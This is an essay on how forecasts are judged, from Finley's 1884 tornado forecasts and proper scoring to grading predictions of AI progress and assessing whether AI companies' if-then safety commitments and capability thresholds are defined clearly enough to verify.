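A long record can also look good without showing any skill. For his tornado forecasts of 1884, Sergeant Finley classified conditions in 18 districts, twice a day, as favorable or unfavorable. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and puts the results in one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
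| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Finley knew nothing. Tornadoes struck in 28% of the cases where he forecast one and in less than 1% of the others. Gilbert proposed a better score, which removes the hits that luck would produce. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from Finley's hits, and from the number of cases with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both, gives

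(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.22.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which he had raised a false alarm, 28/51 − 72/2,752, which gives 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.14 with a third formula. A perfect forecaster would score 1 on all three, and one who never forecast a tornado would score 0 on Gilbert's and Peirce's. The critics agreed that Finley had some skill but not on how to measure it.

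Much of the problem lay in treating Finley's forecasts as plain yes or no. If "favorable" means 100% and "unfavorable" means 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. If they mean 28% and 0.9%, the frequencies that actually followed, his score falls to 0.0153. That is 14% better than the 0.0179 from giving every case the average chance of 1.8%, which matches Doolittle's figure. These probabilities use hindsight, so they make his score look a little better than it should. Finley graded his forecasts as if "favorable" meant "tornado", though "favorable" was arguably the more honest forecast.

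Finley said that his reporting stations, which numbered more than 800, were too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that no one reported.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After a disaster, people look for those who predicted it. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that struck. Someone who forecast a tornado in every district, twice a day, would have predicted all 51 but also raised 2,752 false alarms. Readers who checked only the cases in which a tornado struck would not have seen those false alarms.

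In 2017, Sebastian Lerch and colleagues showed that a proper score stops being proper if the judge applies it only when an extreme event has occurred. They called this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way can improve her expected score by exaggerating the danger, because her forecast is scored only if the event happens. Journalists do the same when they interview the economists who predicted the last crash without asking how many crashes they predicted that never happened.

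A judge who cares mostly about extremes can still choose which cases to check based on their forecasts. Checking every case where the forecaster gave a tornado at least a 20% chance is fair, because the forecaster fixed that list before anyone knew the outcome. Another solution, which Lerch and colleagues recommend, is to score every case but give extreme values more weight in the scoring formula.

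### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can become calibrated anyway, whatever the weather does. The trick is to choose some forecasts at random. Foster later gave a simple version, which works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each.
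2. If the record for one of these numbers is close to right, or she has never used it, she announces that number.
3. Otherwise she finds two neighbors, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower number and too rarely after the higher one. There is always such a pair, because it can't rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%.
4. She picks between the two with a weighted coin.

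If it rains the next day, the record for 40% gets worse and the record for 50% gets better. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right weights, the changes cancel on average, and over many days her errors shrink to about the size of the gaps between her numbers. She needs the coin because, if she chose by a fixed rule, an enemy who controlled the weather could work out her forecast and send rain whenever it was below 50% and sunshine otherwise.

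Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster can pass many tests besides calibration without knowing anything about the subject. His result covers any test that uses only a finite record of forecasts and outcomes and that someone who knew the true probabilities would pass with, say, 95% probability. For every such test, there is a random way of forecasting that passes with at least 95% probability whatever happens. The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature moved first and revealed its probabilities, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. A standard theorem of game theory shows that she can do as well when she moves first, because she may randomize.

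The threat is limited in practice because the ignorant forecaster has to know the test in advance, and for some tests her strategy may take far too much computing. But the results show that a good grade on a test of one forecaster alone does not prove knowledge, however well designed the test is.

One reply is to compare rival forecasters. A proper score measures whether forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, which calibration does not, so Beth beats Ann and would normally beat the coin-tosser too. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify which one, within a fixed time. But if both are ignorant, the comparison will only pick the luckier one.

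Another reply restricts the theories a forecaster may put forward. In 2010 Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two colleagues considered experts whose theories allow them to learn from data, as most statistical models do. Their test requires the expert to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply, and then checks those predictions. An expert who knows how the data arise will pass, but an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. The test can't handle theories outside the permitted class, some of which may be true.

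Comparing rivals is now the normal way to judge AI forecasters, but it also requires many questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, too much to attribute to luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly could not distinguish the performance of the AI system Cassi from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of another AI system said 64 questions were too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

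Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and 64 questions could be too few to detect even a fairly large one. Wilson's series is more informative because the gap fell from 20 points to 1.25 and then to 0.26, so the bots have clearly improved. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd graded a set of forecasts about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the informal predictions in an article he had written in March 2025, the formal ones he had made for a forecasting panel called LEAP from that August, and those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and AI company leaders. Some of the main results were:

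| Quantity and due date | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | On average well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
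| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion, for "frontier revenue" | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He judges that three of his own formal forecasts fell within his stated range and that two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

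He also missed badly in mathematics, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and he calls his estimate "woefully off." The outcome alone doesn't quite justify that, since one in fourteen 7% forecasts should come true, and the outcome favors a rival forecast of 50% over his by only about 7 to 1. His better reason is that he can identify his mistake, which was to expect a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many AI researchers also expected it to take longer, and the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them was about 2054.

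Todd published his review with more than two months of 2026 left. Because the record score on a test can only go up, a December forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in April, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Any count made before the deadline will therefore include too many underestimates relative to overestimates. This hardly affects FrontierMath, where the result was already three times his forecast, but his revenue forecast may still prove too high.

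Some forecasters did expect too much progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some predicted scores of around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score at the end of the year was nearer 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue was running at around $65 billion.

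### One trend or many tests?

Several of the five outcomes in Todd's table had a common cause, so they aren't five independent tests of forecasting ability. AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. Cotra had the same doubt about METR's time horizons in January 2026 and raised her estimate only a little above the slower trend.

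Suppose a forecaster thinks the two trends equally likely and sets all five of her medians between them. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five would come in above her medians would be 1 in 32, so that result would count against her forecasts. If the trend decides all of them, the chance is 1 in 2, and the five outcomes together are no more evidence against her than one would be.

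Most real cases lie in between. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then *n* outcomes carry as much information about an average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five outcomes are worth 1.2, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Even a correlation of 0.1 shrinks the 180 outcomes needed to tell 70% from 60% to fewer than 10. No one has measured the correlation for Todd's questions, but the two test scores and the task length must share a good deal. Work use and revenue depend more on customers, so they are partly separate tests. So are the effects on GDP and employment, which most forecasters correctly expected to be small. Two or three separate tests is a fairer count than five.

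Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because they may all make the same mistake of expecting the slower trend. The ranking of the groups also doesn't prove much about their judgment, because fast progress favors forecasters who are always optimistic. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might well have ranked first.

A different period is more useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on several tests, superforecasters most of all. The tournament period overlaps very little with Todd's eighteen months, so it is close to a second draw. Together the two periods make it more likely that superforecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. The institute's *Assessing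 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters were as accurate as the subject experts across all 38 questions, so they weren't worse forecasters in general.

How a reviewer groups the outcomes can also change the verdict. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their figure of about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the categories, and this seems right, because otherwise a topic counts for more just because the forecasters wrote more predictions about it. But they chose between the methods after they had the data. Reviewers have less to dispute if the forecaster groups related questions in advance and says how much each group will count.

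## Conditional forecasts and what an if-then safety commitment claims

A conditional forecast has the form "if A happens, B will happen with probability *p*." A judge scores it only if A happens and otherwise treats it as void.

Metaculus asks for conditional forecasts in pairs, one for each way the condition could turn out. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of being worth less than $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it did not. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56% forecast would not be scored.

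Philosophers had the same rule long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that people's degrees of belief are "rendered void" if the condition is false. In 1936 Bruno de Finetti proposed that "if A, then B" is true if both happen, false if A happens without B, and neither if A does not happen, in which case a bet on it would return everyone's money.

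Elementary logic has a different rule, under which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* shows how badly this fits uncertain statements. Suppose there is a 50% chance of snow tonight, and a 20% chance that snow would make a road impassable. Under the logic-book rule, the chance that "if it snows, the road will be impassable" is true is

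P(no snow) + P(snow) × P(impassable, given snow) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%.

If the chance of snow falls to 25%, the chance that the forecast counts as correct rises to 80%, although nothing about the road has changed. A rule that counts a forecast as correct whenever its condition doesn't occur could therefore give a forecaster a good record based on conditions that were never met. Similarly, a company whose models have never reached a capability threshold can truthfully say that it has never broken its promise to act at that threshold, but this gives no evidence about whether it would act.

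### When the condition never occurs

One of Metaculus's suggested questions was whether Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt by 2024. There was no default, so a forecaster who said 5% and one who said 95% fared equally well. Even when a condition sometimes holds, evidence builds up slowly. If it holds in one case in twenty, collecting the 180 outcomes needed to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance would take about 3,600 forecasts.

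It can also be unclear whether the condition held. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which scored projections that teams of modelers had made months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, with different assumptions about vaccine uptake, new variants and the like. No scenario matches the world exactly, so they had to decide which ones came close enough. They dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the scenario-weeks to score. Such variants took over after 22 weeks on average, and Omicron made one round obsolete before the projections were released.

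In the weeks when the modelers' assumptions roughly held, the combined projections' 95% intervals contained only about 80% of the outcomes, so the modelers were overconfident even then. The evaluators explained how they chose those weeks, but they chose them after the fact. A forecaster can avoid this by stating in advance how closely conditions must match the assumptions for the forecast to count.

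### When people act on the forecast

In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues describe how their team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated the spread of Ebola in 2014. The team projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million counting unreported ones, if nobody did more to stop the disease or changed their behavior. Partly because of this estimate, US officials called for a rapid increase in aid, and by March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. The epidemic stayed far smaller. In December 2014, CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* put the low end of its estimate for Liberia at about 8,400 total cases by 20 March 2015.

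The first estimate cannot fairly be called a failure or a success, because its condition did not hold and nobody saw how the epidemic would have gone without the extra help. Some of the gap may have come from the aid and some from an estimate that was too high.

The team had also published a second branch that people could check, forecasting that transmission would fall substantially by mid-January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or similar places and burials were safe. Meltzer and colleagues quote an assessment that cases closely followed this prediction once the response took effect, though they are reporting on their own model.

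A forecast can also influence whether its own condition occurs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses markets in which people forecast how well each possible action would work, and the organizer then takes the action with the best forecast. This rule can reward lying. Suppose the market gives plan X a 50% chance of success and plan Y a 70% chance, and pays people for improving its Brier score. A trader believes the true chances are 80% and 90%. If she reports both honestly, the organizer picks Y, and her expected improvement is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If she corrects only the forecast for X, the organizer picks X, and her expected improvement is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. She loses nothing by leaving the forecast for Y uncorrected, because it is void once the organizer picks X.

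The remedy is to give every plan some chance of selection and adjust the scores for that chance. This would be hard to accept when one plan is to release a dangerous AI model.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In such a commitment, a company or regulator decides that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the company will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

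His main example is an AI model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold is the ability to give a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging one. In his notes he suggests this could mean more than 10%, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. A company with such a model could release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it. If the company could not do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

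Karnofsky calls this an "appealing compromise" between people who disagree about when the danger will come. Those who expect it soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. METR's policy director makes the same argument in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Conditional forecasts also allow this kind of agreement. In the snow example, the chance that the road would be blocked if it snowed stayed at 20% while the chance of snow halved, so two people could agree on it even if one expected a blizzard and the other a dry night.

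The compromise doesn't satisfy everyone. Karnofsky accepts that some people who think the risks are huge and imminent will never find the tests cautious enough, and that others see no use in weighing costs and benefits so far ahead. People who agree on what to do at a threshold can also disagree about whether a model has reached it.

### How far companies have adopted it

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

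By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counts what they contain:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
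| Efforts to bring out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Some policies have halting conditions but no capability thresholds. Naver's policy has conditions for halting deployment, and NVIDIA's has conditions for halting development, but METR lists neither company among those with capability thresholds.

The number of companies was still twelve in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers have also drawn on the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

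### Four claims in one commitment

Suppose a company publishes this statement about its newest model, based on Karnofsky's example:

> Our model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. We will test again in six months. If a model gains that ability, we will release it only with safeguards that keep the risk of a catastrophe very low.

This contains a measurement, a forecast, a conditional forecast and a promise, and each needs a different kind of judging.

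The claim to be measured is that the model is below the threshold today. The ideal check would be to give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, and compare how many in each group succeed. Karnofsky calls this experiment impractical, most obviously because people would have to make and release weapons. Most testers instead set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them probably lacks the harder ability, unless the testers didn't bring out its full capability, but passing doesn't establish that a model has that ability.

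Painter warned in 2025 that it was getting harder to find tasks that models fail. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, describes the resulting "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons advice was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A measurement therefore needs a rule for results that don't establish either low or high risk.

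When the company waits six months to test again, it is also forecasting that neither this model nor its successors will cross the threshold in the meantime. Companies can easily make this forecast without noticing. It includes the current model because new tools or further training can make that model more capable. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in six months, so a model comfortably below a threshold in January could have a successor close to that threshold by July. The next test shows whether the forecast was right, provided the company has not changed the test.

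The claim that safeguards will keep the risk very low is a conditional forecast. It is void if the company never releases a model above the threshold, or if the safeguards aren't running as described. Even when the condition holds, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the claim, because such a year is only 1.1 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

The company could add a narrower forecast that people can check sooner, for example, that an outside team given 100 hours will fail to get dangerous advice from the model. That would test the safeguards but wouldn't show how many people will attempt an attack.

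The last claim, that the company will release such a model only with safeguards, is a promise. It needs no probability because the company controls whether it keeps the promise. Outsiders can still forecast whether the company will have to act on it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market on the question. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market's probability was about 0% by April 2026.

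The six parts of a verifiable forecast apply to the four claims like this:

| Part | Measurement | Forecast | Conditional forecast | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event or quantity | The ability | The ability, and which successors count | The safeguards and the harm | The trigger and the action |
| Named source and judge | The test, and someone to check it | The next test, and someone to check it | Records of safeguards and incidents, and someone to assess them | Company records, and an auditor |
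| Issue date on record | Date of the test and version of the model | Date of the forecast | Date of the forecast | Date and version of the policy |
| Window | None, beyond the test date | Until the next test | A stated period after release | A deadline for acting |
| Probability or error bounds | Error bounds | Probability | Probability, given the safeguards | None |
| Rule for unclear cases | Results in the grey zone | A late or altered test | Safeguards that partly fail; attacks of unclear origin | A trigger that may have been met; exceptions |

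If a company's tests miss the ability that its if-then safety commitment covers, the company never has to act, and it can truthfully report that it has kept the commitment even though it is wrong about what its model can do.

### Whether a promise needs a forecaster's standards

On one view, an if-then commitment needs only a clear trigger and a clear action. A tenant who promises to pay the rent on the first of the month doesn't attach a probability, and her landlord doesn't need a long record of earlier promises to know whether she has paid. Hubinger defended Anthropic's original policy in this way, saying that the conditions for pausing were "very clear."

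Karnofsky now asks for even less. He argues that the original goals never depended on ironclad promises, since a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it set for itself. A rigid promise helps a company act well if it predicted the future correctly, but gets in the way if it didn't. He believes that Anthropic's models resist misuse better than they would have without the policy. He helped run that policy, so he isn't neutral, but even a loosely worded standard plausibly changed what people at the company worked on.

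The case for stricter standards is that a promise to pay rent has an obvious trigger, while a promise about dangerous capabilities does not. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because people need to agree on what the text covers before they rely on it. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached the threshold, the promise doesn't require the company to do anything in particular. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that the condition that mattered was unwritten. Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought it a good idea, the critic said, because otherwise they would change the policy. Hubinger replied that he had said the lines were clear, not that they would never move.

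How clear the trigger must be depends on who is relying on the promise. A vague standard may be enough to guide a company's own hiring and budgets. Outsiders who accept further AI development because the company has promised to stop at a certain point need to be able to tell when it has reached that point. They also have reason to want an independent judge. Williams and Freund report the concern that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

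A promise can also depend on a forecast. Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggests an exception for a company whose competitor has made no such commitment and "is close to building more capable models than ours." Calling a competitor "close" is a forecast about work that outsiders mostly can't see, and the suggested wording includes no date or probability and names no one to judge it. A company could invoke the exception at almost any time, and nobody could show that it was wrong to do so.

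## Are the capability thresholds defined well enough to be judged?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe most of their capability thresholds in a sentence or two. An outsider judging whether a model has crossed one needs at least a defined event and a named source and judge, which are the first two of the six parts. Some of the definitions are fairly exact and others are nearly empty. None of the three companies names an outside judge.

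### Biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people without much expertise make biological or chemical weapons. The wording below comes from Anthropic's policy (version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has two levels in each area. At High, it generally promises safeguards before release, and at Critical, it promises them during development too. The table uses the High level.

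| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds," such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
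| Result | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Known biological or chemical threats" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Suppose 50 biology graduates attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with a search engine and four succeed, while another 50 use an AI model and nine succeed. Readers could disagree about whether the model did "significantly help". The success rate more than doubled, but 41 of the 50 people with the model still failed, and a gap of five people might easily be luck. To make the phrase testable, Anthropic would have to specify the task, the comparison group, the minimum gain and how much doubt it would accept.

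The comparison matters as much as the adjective. Suppose 5% of novices could succeed with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI models of 2023, and 20% with a new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points over 2021 but only 5 over 2023. Comparing against a fixed year keeps the threshold from moving as AI spreads, but the test gets harder to run each year because the comparison group has to work without AI tools that people now use routinely.

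Anthropic defines its other biological threshold, for novel weapons, much more precisely. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Footnotes explain that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists, and that the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Nobody could safely run the full experiment, but people who disagreed about the result would still be judging the same event.

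### Cyberattacks and AI research

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. OpenAI rates a model High if the model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets," or automates finding and using "operationally relevant vulnerabilities." It rates a model Critical if, without human intervention, the model can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems." (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

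Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that would follow. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. For example, defenders might prevent the harm by using the model to repair their software before attackers could exploit it.

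Google DeepMind's wording is also close to circular. The uplift is "sufficient" if it leads to harm at "severe scale," but the company doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far above the level in California's Senate Bill 53, which Anterola and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also has a separate document for meeting legal requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

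The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers. Anthropic's includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that a normal generation takes about 20. The faster pace must also last "several months." An outsider would still need to know what counts as a generation, since OpenAI chooses its own model names and release dates.

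One of Google DeepMind's two levels for AI research applies when progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates," but DeepMind doesn't give a rate. The other applies when AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google who are improving AI. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and Google might automate one small team long before it could automate them all.

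### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision on each risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function," which it does not name. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, calls the framework's governance section thin.

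The companies also don't commit to a particular test. OpenAI comes closest, because it sets scores in advance on its automated tests that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. But its framework does not list those scores, and its advisory group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis." Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will rely on.

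About once a year, a third party reviews only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic must get an outside review of the risk assessment itself only if a model has passed the AI-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. Insiders judge whether the model has passed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

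In the table below, "mostly" means an outsider would have only one or two details left to settle, and "partly" means an important term still lacks a clear definition.

| Threshold | Words that carry the decision | What the company would have to fix | Event defined? | Source and judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" | Task, comparison group, size of gain | Partly | Named insiders, no fixed test |
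| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute" | How to tell that a team no longer needs the specialist | Mostly | Named insiders, no fixed test |
| Anthropic, cyber | None | A threshold | No | No |
| Anthropic, AI research | "Double the rate of progress" | A measure of progress | Mostly | Named insiders, no fixed test |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | "Meaningful" | Size of gain | Partly | Named insiders, unpublished scores |
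| OpenAI, cyber (High) | "Reasonably hardened" | A standard of defense | Partly | Named insiders, unpublished scores |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | "Many," "hardened," "novel" | Number of systems, standard of defense, what is new | Partly | Named insiders, unpublished scores |
| OpenAI, AI research (Critical) | "Generational" | What counts as a generation, how many months | Mostly | Named insiders, unpublished scores |
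| Google DeepMind, biology | "Severe scale" | Deaths or dollars, the scenarios | Barely | Unnamed insiders, no fixed test |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "Sufficient," "severe scale" | Deaths or dollars | Barely | Unnamed insiders, no fixed test |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (acceleration) | "Substantially" | A rate and a measure of progress | Barely | Unnamed insiders, no fixed test |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (automation) | "Any team" | One team or every team | Partly | Unnamed insiders, no fixed test |

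### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

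| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds belong to the last of these areas, where the best existing practices combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state a measurable level of risk and the measurable level of safeguards required once that risk is reached. Each pair of levels should follow from a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. A tolerance might be, for example, a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that the company's models contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or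 "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

The overall scores also cover matters such as audits and the role of the board, so they shouldn't be read as grades for clear wording. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and they accept that the grading took judgment. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, but neither has stated a numerical tolerance. Anthropic now says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning."

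### Putting a number on the harm

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold that an auditor could apply to every company. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose to state it as expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The added harm also depends on how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, it falls to $25 million.

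Many attacks need several steps to succeed in a row, so small gains at each step can greatly raise the chance of overall success. Four steps with a 50% chance each give a 6% chance of overall success. Raising the chance at each step to 70% gives 24%.

Reliable numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this harm by 1% would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a threshold of $5 billion would fall in the middle of that range. They call their inputs illustrative and note that the annual total doesn't match the California law, which counts property damage from a single incident.

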